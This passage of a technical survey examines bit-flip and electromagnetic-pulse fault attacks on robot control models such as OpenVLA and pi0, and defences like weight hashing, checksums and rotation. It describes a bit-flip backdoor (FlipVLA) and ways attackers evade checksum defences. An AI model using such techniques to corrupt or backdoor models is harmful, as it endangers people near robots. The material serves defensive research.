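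A silent fault can still cause fast movement. The robot carries out 30 actions per second, so a joint could turn at up to 300° per second without exceeding the limit of 10° per step.

These classes describe a planned movement, not whether the arm completes the task. A small change could make the gripper miss the cube, while the arm might recover from a silent fault and finish normally. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the success rates reported for the attacks on OpenVLA and π0.

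### Simulated faults by place in the network

Horvath and colleagues first simulated the faults in software, replacing one 16-byte block with random bytes in each trial. They used eight observations recorded while the arm was working and tested 4,000 faults for each row of the table below. The table shows the percentage of faults in each class; the remaining faults changed nothing.

| Where the random block appears | Detected (NaN) | Silent | Small | Erratic | Δ of 100° or more |
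|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one camera's image encoder | 40.2 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weights of the language model | 22.9 | 31.9 | 42.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Expert weights, in one denoising step | 41.8 | 0.2 | 54.2 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Expert weights, stored and used in all ten steps | 47.4 | 0.7 | 16.6 | 35.4 | 20.4 |
| Cache, from when the language model writes it | 19.7 | 3.3 | 48.3 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
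| Cache, as read in one denoising step | 19.3 | 0.4 | 61.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Infinity or NaN appears in 22% of random blocks, and the language model's NaN rate was close to that, which suggests that large finite numbers rarely break its computation. NaNs were about twice as common in the image encoder and the expert, so large finite numbers probably overflow more often there.

Silent faults came mainly from the image encoder and the language model, with median plan changes of 27° and 24°. This is probably because these faults leave the expert undamaged, so it still plans a smooth movement, but from distorted information about the scene. Within the language model, the share of silent faults fell from 58% in the first four layers to 2% in the last four. An error in an early layer spreads to the keys and values of every later layer, while an error near the end reaches only a small part of what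 the expert reads.

The largest plan changes had a narrower source, the matrices that compute values for attention. Among 2,000 random blocks in the language model's weights, 63 fell in these matrices, and 28 of those faults changed the plan by 100° or more. None of the 65 faults in the matrices that compute keys did. A plausible explanation is that the expert's shares of attention always add up to 1, so a corrupted key can only direct attention to the wrong place, whereas a corrupted value can pass an enormous number directly to the expert.

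FlipVLA's backdoor worked mainly through keys, but the two findings are compatible because a robot can fail its task even when its plan changes by less than 100°.

Within the expert, the effect depended strongly on how long the fault lasted. A block that was wrong in one denoising step usually produced NaN or a small change, because later steps corrected most of the error. Faults in the last step, which no later step could correct, caused jagged changes of 13° to 18°. When the same kind of fault stayed in memory and affected all ten steps, the share of erratic plans rose from 3.7% to 35.4%, so repeated denoising protects much less against a persistent fault.

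The team also simulated faults in activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers. These rarely caused silent faults: 4.5% in the image encoder, 5.7% in the language model and 0.1% in one denoising step. Between 23% and 28% produced NaN.

The simulations have two main weaknesses. They cover only eight observations of one task, so thousands of trials do not show how the rates would vary across scenes. A second implementation of the policy also gave 43% erratic plans for stored expert weights, instead of 35%. Its rates of silent faults, erratic plans and very large changes for weights and cached features otherwise agreed with those of the first to within 1.2 percentage points.

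### Pulses during operation

In the physical tests, the team aimed pulses at different stages of the computation while the policy was running. The table shows the percentage of pulses in each class.

| Stage | Detected (NaN) | Silent | Small | Erratic | Δ of 100° or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder for the side camera | 17.5 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model | 16.3 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
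| Last few denoising steps | 24.8 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Last denoising step only | 32.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

About two-thirds of the pulses aimed at the image encoder or language model had no effect on the plan. Combining two pulses, one during the language model's computation and one in the last denoising step, mainly raised the rate of NaNs, to 49.1%. Horvath and colleagues report rates but not the number of pulses, so the uncertainty in the smaller figures is hard to judge.

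In the first runs on the image encoder and language model, silent faults changed the plan by a median of 21° to 26° and by at most 73°. Pulses in the last denoising steps caused only jagged changes of 10° to 21°.

A few pulses during the language model's computation were much more dangerous. They changed the plan by 119° to 359° and moved several joints at once through most of their range. The arm made these movements in 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, and the largest drove its shoulder joint into the end stop. In one filmed episode, the arm had placed the cube in the box and was returning to its rest position when it suddenly rose and lunged towards a hand reaching into the box.

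According to the paper's abstract, the arm twice "attempted to pinch the paper author". The corrupted bytes are random, so the attacker cannot aim the arm at a person, although the word "attempted" implies otherwise. Whether the arm hits someone depends on who is within reach. An unpredictable lunge may still be as dangerous as a deliberate one to someone working beside the arm.

The transient fault spoiled only one action chunk, so the arm returned to its normal course within about two seconds and was undamaged. Where the old and new chunks overlap, the robot's software blends them, giving the old one 30% of the weight, so a bad chunk can still briefly affect the arm's motion after its replacement arrives. Recovery limits how long the danger lasts, but the arm could still injure someone in the first half-second.

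### Where simulation and hardware agree and differ

The physical faults followed the simulated pattern across the language model's layers. Among plans that changed but were neither erratic nor NaN, silent faults made up 59% when the pulse hit the first four layers and 10% when it hit the last four. For simulated faults in the weights, the shares were 73% and 3%. As the simulation predicted, faults in the last denoising step gave NaN or jagged plans and were hardly ever silent.

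The pulse results matched the simulations less well for the image encoders. Silent faults made up 23% of silent and small changes under the pulses, compared with 68% for simulated weight faults and 6% for simulated activation faults. Horvath and colleagues infer that the pulses probably damaged both weights and activations, which would explain the intermediate figure.

NaNs were much more common on hardware than in the simulations. For the language model, 52% to 66% of changed plans contained NaN on hardware, compared with 19% to 36% in the simulations. The team concludes that one pulse often corrupts several blocks. If each corrupted block had an independent chance of causing NaN, about three per pulse would produce similar rates.

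Plans that changed by 100° or more were rarer on hardware, making up at most 0.7% of changed plans in the language model, compared with 1% to 3% in simulation. The reason is unclear, because several corrupted blocks would give each pulse more chances to cause such a change, but an accompanying NaN would hide some of them. The simulation is therefore a good guide to which kinds of failure occur at each stage, but not to how often a pulse causes the worst ones.

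### Faults during model loading

When the robot starts, its software copies the expert's weights into memory once and uses that copy for every later chunk. A pulse during copying can therefore leave a persistent fault. The file on disk remains correct, so restarting the policy without another pulse removes the fault.

Horvath and colleagues applied a pulse during each of 163 loads. Two loads crashed, and 17% had corrupted weights, with one to six random blocks each. The published percentages correspond to 27 corrupted loads. The team classified each one by its worst plan on the eight recorded observations:

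| Result | Corrupted loads | Share | Share in simulation, one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN | 16 | 59% | 47% |
| Erratic | 9 | 33% | 35% |
| Silent | 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| Small change, below 6° | 2 | 7% | 17% |

The agreement is good for a sample this small, but the 95% confidence interval for the erratic share is about 17% to 54%, so the real rate could be considerably higher or lower than the simulated one. The higher NaN rate on hardware makes sense because every load that gave NaN had at least two random blocks.

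The size of the random numbers determined whether a load gave NaN or an erratic policy. In 14 of the 16 NaN loads, the corrupted weights already contained a NaN. The other two contained numbers above 40,000, which overflowed during computation because the largest finite FP16 number is 65,504. None of the erratic loads contained a NaN or a number that large.

The largest change, 192°, came from a fault in a single block of eight weights. The weights had all been below 0.05 in magnitude, but the fault replaced them with numbers such as −24,768 and −977, and all eight test plans became erratic. The roughly 100 selected flips that stopped π0 were in INT8 weights, which cannot take values of this size.

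Nine of the 163 attempts, about one in 18, produced an erratic policy. An attacker would usually have to restart the robot several times to get one, which might attract attention, but could leave once the fault was in memory. When the team ran erratic policies on the moving arm, every plan contained a jump of more than 10° between steps, and 83% exceeded the joint limits. The shoulder joint moved between 73° and 113° away from its rest position. New images couldn't bring the arm back to normal, because the damaged weights also computed the next plan.

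### What a NaN check catches

The standard software for this arm stops the episode when a chunk contains NaN. For most experiments, the team changed it to discard that chunk and continue with the previous plan, which let them test more pulses in one run. With the original software, many of the attacks would have stopped the arm.

The check would catch most of the serious faults in these experiments, counting a fault as serious if it gave a NaN, silent or erratic plan. NaNs made up about 80% of serious faults for pulses aimed at the language model, 71% for the image encoder and 64% for faults during loading. The share would probably be lower if each pulse corrupted only one block, because NaNs made up only 40% of serious faults in the simulations that corrupted one random block of the language model's weights.

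All the large lunges passed the check because their plans contained only finite numbers. A second check that limits joint positions and jumps between steps would catch them, because a plan counts as erratic only if it breaks one of those limits. It would also have caught every plan in the moving-arm tests with persistent faults, but it would miss silent faults, which changed plans by up to 73° in the first runs. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy, the remedy for FlipVLA's backdoor, would also reveal the persistent faults.

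A NaN check is also likely to be less useful on other robots. Horvath and colleagues expect pulses on a board without memory encryption to change fewer bytes and cause fewer NaNs in 16-bit models, so more faults would pass the check. In an INT8 policy, weights cannot become NaN, although a corrupted scale or activation still could. The selected INT8 flips that stopped OpenVLA and π0 produced finite but wrong actions, so a NaN check would offer little protection against them.

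## Random errors from low voltage: the CREATE study of planners and controllers

Some chip designers lower the supply voltage to save energy and accept that the hardware will make errors. The energy a circuit uses per operation grows roughly with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.75 volts saves about 31%. But transistors switch more slowly at the lower voltage. If a calculation has not finished when the clock ticks, the chip stores an unfinished result with some bits wrong. The top bits are wrong most often, because carries must pass through the lower bits to reach them.

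Manufacturers normally prevent these timing errors with a safety margin. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators*, give an example margin that allows 15% extra delay for ageing and 5% for differences between transistors. They argue that such worst-case margins waste energy on neural networks, which tolerate many errors. *ThUnderVolt* (2018) had already proposed running each layer of a network at its own reduced voltage.

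Robots have a particular reason to lower chip voltage, because they run on batteries. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) cite a report that computing used over half the power of some four-legged robots. They measured how many timing errors such a system can tolerate before it fails.

### A Minecraft agent with errors in its arithmetic

The team mainly tested JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, divides a task such as "obtain a stone pickaxe" into subtasks. A controller with 61 million parameters then uses the game's images to choose each movement. A task usually has 5 to 20 subtasks of hundreds of steps each. If a subtask is unfinished after 600 steps, the planner runs again. The task fails if it is unfinished after 12,000 steps.

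Xie and colleagues ran both models in INT8 and randomly flipped bits in the results of their matrix multiplications and convolutions. The bit error rate is the probability that any given bit is flipped. They left the stored weights intact because they assumed ECC would correct memory errors. The errors were therefore transient, unlike the persistent weight flips that stopped OpenVLA and π0.

CREATE's design lowers the voltage of only the arithmetic units, and a chip that also lowered the voltage of its memory would behave differently. *BERRY* (2023) describes how on-chip memory at low voltage develops bit errors that stay in the same places, sometimes more per word than ECC can correct.

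The team compared the models with every bit equally likely to flip. For the energy estimates, they used error rates from circuit simulations, in which the top bits fail more often. Success followed similar trends under both assumptions. Real errors may also be less independent than either assumption allows. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in individual logic gates of a production-class graphics processor and found that most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Low-voltage timing errors have a different cause, so they may not follow the same pattern.

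### Two thresholds 5,000 times apart

Success dropped sharply near a bit error rate of 2 × 10^−8 when only the planner had errors, and near 10^−4 when only the controller did. Xie and colleagues repeated each condition at least 100 times and give a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 5%. That is slightly optimistic, since 90 successes in 100 attempts leave a margin of about 6 percentage points, but it hardly matters when the two error rates are this far apart.

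The number of errors in a model depends on how many bits it computes as well as the error rate per bit. Judging by the planner's dimensions, one call produces roughly a billion intermediate results. At 24 bits each, a rate of 2 × 10^−8 means about 500 flips per call. A planner call takes about 50 times as many operations as a controller step, so it has more errors at the same rate. This could explain a factor of about 50, but not 5,000.

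Xie and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how often each model runs. The agent may follow one bad plan for hundreds of steps, whereas a bad movement affects one step and the controller can correct it at the next. Several different movements are also often acceptable at a given step. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test the effect of how often each model runs separately, for example by calling the planner more often.

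The evidence is better for their other explanation, which concerns normalisation. Language models repeatedly rescale their features, and a common method divides each feature by the root mean square of all of them:

y(i) = x(i) / √(mean of x²)

Suppose a layer has 4,096 features of size 1, and an error turns one of them into 1,000. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 15.7, so normalisation shrinks the other 4,095 features to about a sixteenth of their proper size.

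Large language models are especially vulnerable because a few of their features, called outliers, are extremely large. The number format must have a wide enough range to represent these outliers, so it also allows large errors. In one example, a fault moved the mean of the planner's features from 5.36 to 9.93. In the controller, whose features are more uniform, a fault moved the standard deviation only from 7.05 to 7.21. These examples illustrate the effect, but they don't measure the difference between the planner and the controller, because one reports a mean and the other a standard deviation.

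The results of injecting errors into one component at a time fit this account. The planner was much more sensitive to errors in the matrices whose outputs feed into normalisation than in those that compute attention keys, while the controller's components differed little in sensitivity. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe the same pattern in two language models tested without a robot or game. One was Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA. They also found earlier layers more vulnerable, which matches the position of OpenVLA's most damaging weight bits.

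A VLA such as OpenVLA contains a large language model, like the planner, but runs at every step, like the controller. It should be fragile if the outlier explanation holds, but frequent correction should make it tolerant of errors, so the planner's threshold may not apply to it.

### Searching for a tree and chopping it down

The controller's tolerance for errors also depended on the task. Success at collecting logs or stone fell abruptly beyond an error rate of 10^−4, while success at obtaining chicken or wool declined gradually. Xie and colleagues explain that chopping and mining need a fixed sequence of actions, which one mistake can interrupt, while animals move unpredictably and the task already allows for variation.

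Error tolerance also changed within a single subtask. While the agent looked for a tree, errors mostly caused small detours. Once it started chopping, it had to strike the same block repeatedly, and errors could stop it from finishing. A robot arm probably has similar stages, since a small deviation matters less when the arm is reaching for a cup than when it is gripping it.

The controller's own probabilities reveal these stages. If p(i) is the probability it gives to action i, their entropy is

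H = −(p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + …)

Entropy is zero when the controller is certain of one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. It was high during the search and low during chopping. An error is less likely to change a confident choice, but a wrong choice does far more harm when only one action would work than when many would.

### Three remedies

Xie and colleagues first changed the circuit so that it sets impossible results to zero. The chip adds up products in 24 bits, which can hold values of over 8 million, but normal results occupy a small part of that range. A flip in bit 20 changes a result by about a million, which usually puts it outside the normal range. Zero is a reasonable replacement because most correct results are close to zero. Small errors remain, and the network has to tolerate them.

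For the planner, they also multiplied certain weight matrices by a rotation matrix, which spreads each outlier over many features. The smallest version turns the pair (x, y) into

((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2)

so (10, 0) becomes about (7.1, 7.1). With 4,096 features, a single outlier of 64 becomes 4,096 features of size 1. The root mean square is unchanged, and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, so the planner's output stays the same when there are no errors. The narrower range of features also lets the circuit reject smaller errors.

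CREATE adjusts the controller's voltage to the stage of the task. A small network, which runs at full voltage, predicts the entropy from the image and the subtask, and the chip lowers the controller's voltage when the predicted entropy is high. Updating the voltage every step or every five steps preserved success, but every 10 or 20 steps was too slow.

| Remedy | Gain when used alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|
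| Setting out-of-range results to zero | Planner success at a rate of 10^−5 rose from 0% to 85% (wooden pickaxe) and 83% (stone pickaxe) | 0.08% more chip area, 0.10% more power |
| Rotating the planner's weights | Success at 2 × 10^−5 rose by 43% and 40% | A one-time change to the weights |
| Adapting the controller's voltage | 7.3% lower effective voltage at the same success rate | 0.13% more area and 0.14% more power for the regulators, plus the predictor |

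The first two remedies work much better together. With both, the planner-based agent obtained the stone pickaxe in 90.4% of attempts at an error rate of 10^−6 and in 85.6% at 10^−2, where about a fifth of all 24-bit results contain at least one wrong bit. Rotation's success is the strongest support for the outlier explanation, because rotation changes how the features are distributed but not how often the planner runs.

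At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded across eight Minecraft tasks. Zeroing restored 71% of its error-free success rate on average, and adding rotation raised that to 97%. When the team instead lowered the voltage as far as each task allowed, all three remedies together cut computing energy by 40.6% compared with normal voltage.

CREATE used 35.0% and 33.8% less energy on the two pickaxe tasks than the best existing method. Among the existing methods, running every calculation twice at least doubles the work, and methods that use checksums to find and repeat faulty calculations had to repeat too many below 0.85 volts. The team estimates that a robot's battery would last 15% to 30% longer, assuming computing uses at least about as much energy as its motors. These figures come from simulations of a chip layout, not from a manufactured chip in a robot.

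### OpenVLA, RoboFlamingo, Octo and RT-1

Xie and colleagues also applied the remedies to four robot policies. They treated OpenVLA and RoboFlamingo (a VLA with about 2.6 billion parameters) as planners and applied zeroing and rotation to them. They treated Octo (27 million parameters) and RT-1 (35 million) as controllers and applied zeroing and adaptive voltage. They tested each policy on three tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a cabinet for OpenVLA or opening a drawer for RT-1.

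Computing energy fell by an average of 50.7% for the planners and 39.3% for the controllers. Xie and colleagues state that task quality was maintained, but they give neither success rates nor the error rate at which each unprotected policy fails. The results are therefore evidence that the remedies carry over to VLAs, but they don't show that OpenVLA is as fragile as the Minecraft planner or that Octo is as tolerant as the controller.

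Adaptive voltage also relies on action probabilities. A policy such as π0, whose decoder does not produce them, would need another way to detect critical stages.

### Random flips in graphics memory

The results for memory errors were less reassuring. In *SAVE*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated the random bit flips that radiation, heat or unstable voltage can cause in the memory of graphics processors. The models they tested included two robot policies, CogACT and RDT, and Decision Transformer, which learns to choose actions from recorded behaviour. They report that a single flip could reduce CogACT's accuracy by up to 99%. Decision Transformer failed completely after 6 flips in physically neighbouring memory.

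For these three models, however, an output counted as accurate if the action was reachable. An arm that moved to the wrong place would pass, so the tests are weak evidence of whether a robot would complete its task. A failed output was an impossible command, which a check of joint limits might catch. The main tests also appear to have used 32-bit floating-point values, so they do not contradict the finding that 300 random INT8 flips barely affected OpenVLA.

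Zheng and colleagues protect a model by keeping its most vulnerable calculations in a few megabytes of reliable memory and comparing its weights with a copy held by the main processor. The model stayed accurate after about 4,000 flips and ran less than 9% slower. The main processor had 20% more work, and its memory had to be free of errors.

There is little other direct evidence on robots. The 2026 survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* notes that radiation studies of vision models apply to robots only if researchers match the simulated faults to the device and trace the errors to the robot's actions. Two other papers from 2026, *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* and *Blackout vs. Freeze*, concern faulty joints and cameras, which do not corrupt the network's arithmetic.

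### Why tolerance of random errors is no protection against chosen ones

A policy that fails after a few random flips is also vulnerable to an attacker, who could choose the same bits. But a policy that tolerates random flips may still be vulnerable, because an attacker can choose flips whose errors add up instead of largely cancelling, as random errors do.

*Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) proves how this cancellation works in a simple policy. It stores each action as a list of D entries, all of the same size but with different signs, and picks the action whose list best matches the observation. If each sign flips independently with probability p, less than one half, then

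probability of a changed action ≤ 2A · exp(−D(1 − 2p)²Δ²/8)

where A is the number of actions and Δ is the winning action's lead. Take 10 actions with 10,000 entries each, a lead of 0.1 and p = 0.1. About 10,000 of the 100,000 signs flip, yet the action changes with a probability below 0.7%. An attacker would instead flip only entries that support the winning action. If all entries contribute equally, each such flip reduces the lead by 0.0002, so just over 500 are enough.

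In a deep network the contrast can be much greater, because some bits matter far more than others. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which adapts weight rotation as a defence against selected flips, tested random flips in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Each of the 500 trials flipped about 200,000 of the model's 680 million weight bits. Most left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined its predictions, and the study traced such failures to single bits. If one fatal bit caused each failure, the model would have only about 180 of them. An attacker with a good search needs to find only one, but a test with 300 random flips would hit one about once in 13,000 attempts.

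The harmless random flips in the attacks on OpenVLA and π0 are compatible with the same explanation. CREATE's thresholds are an even poorer measure of resistance to attack, because its errors last for only one calculation. Its circuit also detects results outside the normal range, and an attacker can avoid detection by choosing INT8 flips that keep every result within that range.

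## Protecting a few percent of the weights, and the other defences

An attacker can choose INT8 flips that produce ordinary-looking numbers, so the most direct defence is to check the weights themselves. A policy with 7 billion INT8 weights takes up 7 gigabytes, and checking all of them may take more memory and time than a robot's small computer has. Gao and colleagues therefore tested whether it is enough to protect the few percent of weights where flips do the most damage.

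### A new search for each defence

The team assumed that an attacker cannot change a protected weight. For each defence, they removed the protected weights from the candidates, ranked the remaining bits again and flipped the highest-ranked ones.

A weaker test would have replayed the flips that broke the undefended policy and skipped any that hit a protected weight. Almost any defence would pass that test, because the defender chooses what to protect from the same list of flips. An attacker who learns which weights are protected will look for damaging bits in the others, and only a new search can show how many there are.

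Even so, the results may overstate how well the protection works, because the search ranks the bits only once. Ranking them again after every flip increased the deviation of the undefended OpenVLA by almost half.

### One early layer and the action head

The first test used recorded images and counted a policy as broken once its actions deviated by more than 0.5 per step.

| Protected weights | Share of all weights | Deviation after 3 flips | Flips needed to break the policy |
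|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.83 | 3 |
| Action head | 2.3% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Action head and layer 1 | 5.3% | 0.14 | 100 |
| Layers 0 to 5 | 20.6% | 0.12 | 100 |

Guarding only the action head gave almost no protection, although one flip there can ruin OpenVLA-OFT. A new search found flips in layer 1 that did nearly as much harm. This early layer of the language model also holds OpenVLA's most damaging bits. Guarding both the action head and layer 1 raised the threshold from 3 flips to 100. Covering layers 0 to 5 brought no further gain, so the remaining damage probably comes from later layers.

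The threshold of 100 flips is approximate. Gao and colleagues tested the undefended policy with 3, 10 and 100 flips. If they used the same budgets for the defended policy, the threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 100.

The second test measured closed-loop success. The undamaged policy succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts.

| Protected weights | Share of all weights | Success after 3 flips | After 10 flips | After 100 flips |
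|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | not listed |
| Layer 1 | 3.1% | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Random slice | 3.0% | 10% | not listed | not listed |

With layer 1 guarded, the policy still succeeded in 60% of attempts after 100 flips, compared with 10% after only 3 flips when a random slice of about the same size was guarded. The random slice is easy to beat because it has only a 3% chance of covering any particular damaging bit. Guarding a different complete layer would have been a harder test. Still, the difference between 24 successes and 3 leaves little doubt that the choice of weights matters.

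The attack still did some damage to the protected policy. Successes fell from 27 to 18, a drop that would occur by chance about one time in 65, and the new search had found effective flips in layers 9, 19 and 23. Gao and colleagues describe the result as at least a 33-fold increase in the flip budget. That is correct if the attacker wants the robot to fail every time, but causing occasional failures takes fewer flips.

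### Two tables, probably two policies

The two tables appear to cover different policies, although neither names its policy and the paper's abstract attributes both results to "a direct head". In the first table, the undefended deviation of 0.83 matches OpenVLA-OFT. The first table cannot be for OpenVLA, because three flips moved OpenVLA's actions by only 0.105, too little to count as broken. The second table matches OpenVLA, which succeeded in 90% of attempts when undamaged and in none after three flips.

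If so, there is no closed-loop result for a protected OpenVLA-OFT. The closed-loop result matters more for safety, and it covers only the token decoder. The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient, because it equals about 62% of OpenVLA-OFT's usual action size. A deviation of the same relative size stopped OpenVLA in all 50 attempts.

Guarding 14% of π0's action expert did not stop the attack, though Gao and colleagues give no success rate or flip count. The expert holds only about 9% of π0's parameters, so they guarded roughly 1.3% of the whole model, less than half the share that helped OpenVLA. Guarding the entire expert might be practical, since it takes up only about 0.3 gigabytes in INT8. They do not report testing this, and a new search might then find enough damaging bits in the vision-language backbone.

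All these experiments assume that protection works perfectly. Gao and colleagues built no mechanism to detect or repair a flip, so they could not measure the runtime overhead of protection. They also chose the weights to guard by studying one kind of attack. FlipVLA's 68 flips were in OpenVLA-OFT's projector, so guarding the action head and layer 1 would not have stopped that backdoor. The scales that INT8 weights share need protection too. *Rotated Robustness* cites recent work in which attackers corrupted such scales and existing protection for critical bits was insufficient.

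### Parity and error-correcting codes

A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. For example, the INT8 weight 10 is 00001010 in binary, which has two ones. Flipping its sign bit makes three, so the parity no longer matches. A second flip in the same group makes the number even again, so the parity check misses both flips. ECC adds several check bits, each covering a different selection of the data, so that the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit.

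Gao and colleagues estimate that one extra byte for every eight would take about 0.9 gigabytes in an INT8 model with 7 billion parameters, and that checking would add time. At the same ratio, protecting only OpenVLA's layer 1 would take about 27 megabytes. But hardware ECC normally covers the whole memory, so selective protection would probably have to run in software.

Parity can also work without extra memory. In a scheme for vision transformers, Karamat and colleagues replace the lowest bit of every parameter with a parity bit, and the software sets the parameter to zero if the parity is wrong. Accuracy stayed above 85% with about one bit in 50,000 flipped. This check would catch every flip in the attacks on OpenVLA and π0, because they flip only one bit per weight. An attacker who knew about the check could flip two bits in each targeted weight instead, which would raise the number of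 flips needed for OpenVLA from 3 to about 6.

Vendors recommend ECC against Rowhammer, but GPUThor defeated it by flipping several bits in one block. Horvath and colleagues expect a concentrated electromagnetic pulse to have a similar effect, because it tends to cause clusters of errors. They add that the chips in small devices often lack ECC. ECC also offers no protection once an attacker can write to memory through a corrupted page table, because the memory controller computes correct check bits for the attacker's values.

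### Checksums over groups of weights

A checksum condenses many numbers into a few bits. RADAR, a defence first tested on image classifiers, stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and recomputes it while the model runs. If the new checksum doesn't match the stored one, RADAR suppresses the whole group. With 512 weights per group, the stored checksums for 7 billion weights take up about 3.4 megabytes.

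Such a short checksum is easy to evade. If it depends on the sum of the integers in the group, an attacker can flip one sign bit to raise a weight by 128 and another to lower a different weight by 128, leaving the sum unchanged. *Rotated Robustness* tested RADAR against an attacker who knew its settings. In three language models, one flip ruined the undefended version, and two flips were enough with RADAR. An ordinary gradient search against RADAR made all eight of the paper's language models fail within 100 flips.

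RADAR's response to an error can do more harm than the error itself. The team flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits at random, in 1,000 trials on each of four models. The models failed in at most 3.4% of trials without RADAR and in every trial with it. At that rate of flips, about 70% of the groups contain at least one, so RADAR suppresses much of the model. A robot that detects so many errors should stop instead of running what is left of its policy.

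How much RADAR slows a model depends on how the model produces its output. On a data-centre GPU, RADAR added 2% to 5% to the time taken to process a long input in one pass, but up to 131% to the time taken to generate a single token. It would probably slow OpenVLA, which generates seven tokens per action, more than OpenVLA-OFT, which needs only one pass per chunk of actions. Checking the weights once per action instead of once per token would reduce the difference.

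### Periodic hashing

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 condenses any amount of data into 256 bits, and there is no practical way to change the data without changing the hash. A hash check would therefore detect the paired flips that defeat RADAR. Horvath and colleagues proposed, but did not test, hashing the weights in memory at set intervals or whenever the processor is idle, and comparing the results with trusted values in secure storage.

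To save time, a robot could hash only its most critical layers. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) describes two earlier systems, HashTag and ACCHashtag, that do this for smaller networks. If, for illustration, a computer hashes one gigabyte per second, checking a 7-gigabyte policy takes 7 seconds, during which OpenVLA produces about 29 actions. Checking layer 1 alone takes about 0.2 seconds, less time than OpenVLA needs to produce one action.

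A hash check right after loading would have caught all 27 corrupted loads in the SmolVLA experiments before the arm moved. But it would miss a transient fault like the one that made the arm lunge, because the stored weights can be correct again by the next check. An attacker who controls the computer could also disable the check, so it has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

### Computing the same result twice

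Repeating a computation and comparing the results can detect transient faults. Horvath and colleagues suggest doing this for important operations, such as loading weights. An electromagnetic pulse leaves random values, so even two pulses would be very unlikely to corrupt both runs in the same way. With a flow-matching decoder, both runs must start from the same noise for the comparison to work.

Running the whole policy twice on one chip would double the time per action from 0.24 to 0.48 seconds. A persistent fault would also produce the same wrong action both times unless the second run used its own copy of the weights, which would take another 7 gigabytes for OpenVLA.

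An option with less overhead is to test the model periodically. LM-Fix, a defence for language models that Karamat and colleagues describe, feeds the model a fixed input and compares the result with a stored reference. It needs up to 5% more memory, partly for data used to repair the weights. It misses flips that barely change the result for that input, so a self-test on an ordinary scene might miss FlipVLA's backdoor.

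### Rotating the weights

Other defences are designed to make flips less harmful. Many require retraining or redesigning the network, and Yan and colleagues list accuracy losses of 1.2% to 4.1% for four of them. *Rotated Robustness* avoids retraining by applying the same kind of rotation used for CREATE's Minecraft planner.

The eight language models in the study include Llama 2, which is part of OpenVLA. In the undefended version, flipping a single sign bit in layer 1 raised the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 5.2 to about 21,800. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The bits that do the most damage when flipped in OpenVLA are also in layer 1.

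The flipped weight multiplies the input feature with the largest peak in its layer, 9.44. If the flip changes the weight by Δ, the output shifts by up to 9.44Δ. The rotation can spread this feature over all 4,096 inputs, so that each one carries at most

9.44 / √4096 ≈ 0.15

of it. A flip of the same size then shifts the output by only about 0.15Δ through this feature, although other features add to the error.

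The attacker searched the rotated weights from scratch and recalculated the gradient after every flip. Without a defence, all eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, six stayed below 100 throughout the 100-flip test, and the other two exceeded it after 79 and 99 flips. Llama 2 ended with a perplexity of 5.3, almost its normal score. Reproducing the effect of the flip that broke Llama 2 took 12,197 bit changes in the rotated model, though a different attack might need fewer.

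Rotation increased the time to process a long input by 5% to 14% and the time to generate a token by up to 10%. A general-purpose rotation, designed to improve low-precision models, protected the larger models about as well as the study's own method. Most of the benefit for a model of OpenVLA's size may therefore come from rotation itself.

Of the defences tested only on other networks, this one looks the most promising for OpenVLA, because it strengthens the language model, which is OpenVLA's weakest part. But a language model with a perplexity of 100 is close to useless, whereas a small constant error can be enough to make a robot fail. According to the study, which tested only text models, images may produce different large features. A robot version would need a new attack aimed at the actions, followed by closed-loop tests.

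### Moving the weights in memory

An attacker must know where a bit is to target it. Yan and colleagues insert dummy layers and neurons that leave a network's output unchanged but shift the real weights to unpredictable positions each time the model loads. An attacker who targets a particular bit then flips a more or less random one.

They tested this on five image classifiers. Ten selected flips reduced the accuracy of one of them, ResNet-50, from 75.8% to 0.1% without the defence, but left it at about 75.8% with the defence. When attackers who knew the method but not the random positions also flipped the bits around each expected position, the accuracy of the five networks fell by at most about 9 percentage points. The defence added 6.6% to the running time of a small classifier.

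Flipping nearby bits is a weak form of adaptation, because the attacker doesn't try to find where the weights have moved. Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker may discover a fixed layout while mapping the memory, and that repeatedly moving gigabytes of weights uses a lot of memory bandwidth. Yan and colleagues suggest changing the layout about every 10 minutes, assuming that Rowhammer can take hours. GPUThor took over a computer in about a minute, and an attacker with that much access could read the memory and find the weights.

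The number format also matters, because random flips do far more harm in BF16 than in INT8. Moving a BF16 policy's weights might therefore turn a hidden backdoor into an obvious failure. The operator would be more likely to notice, but the robot could still move dangerously.

The dummy layers would also need changes for some VLAs. Each one applies the activation function a second time, which is harmless only if the function leaves its own output unchanged. GELU, which OpenVLA-OFT's projector uses, turns 1 into 0.84 and then 0.84 into 0.67. The dummy neurons don't have this problem because their weights are all zero.

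### Finding and repairing the damage

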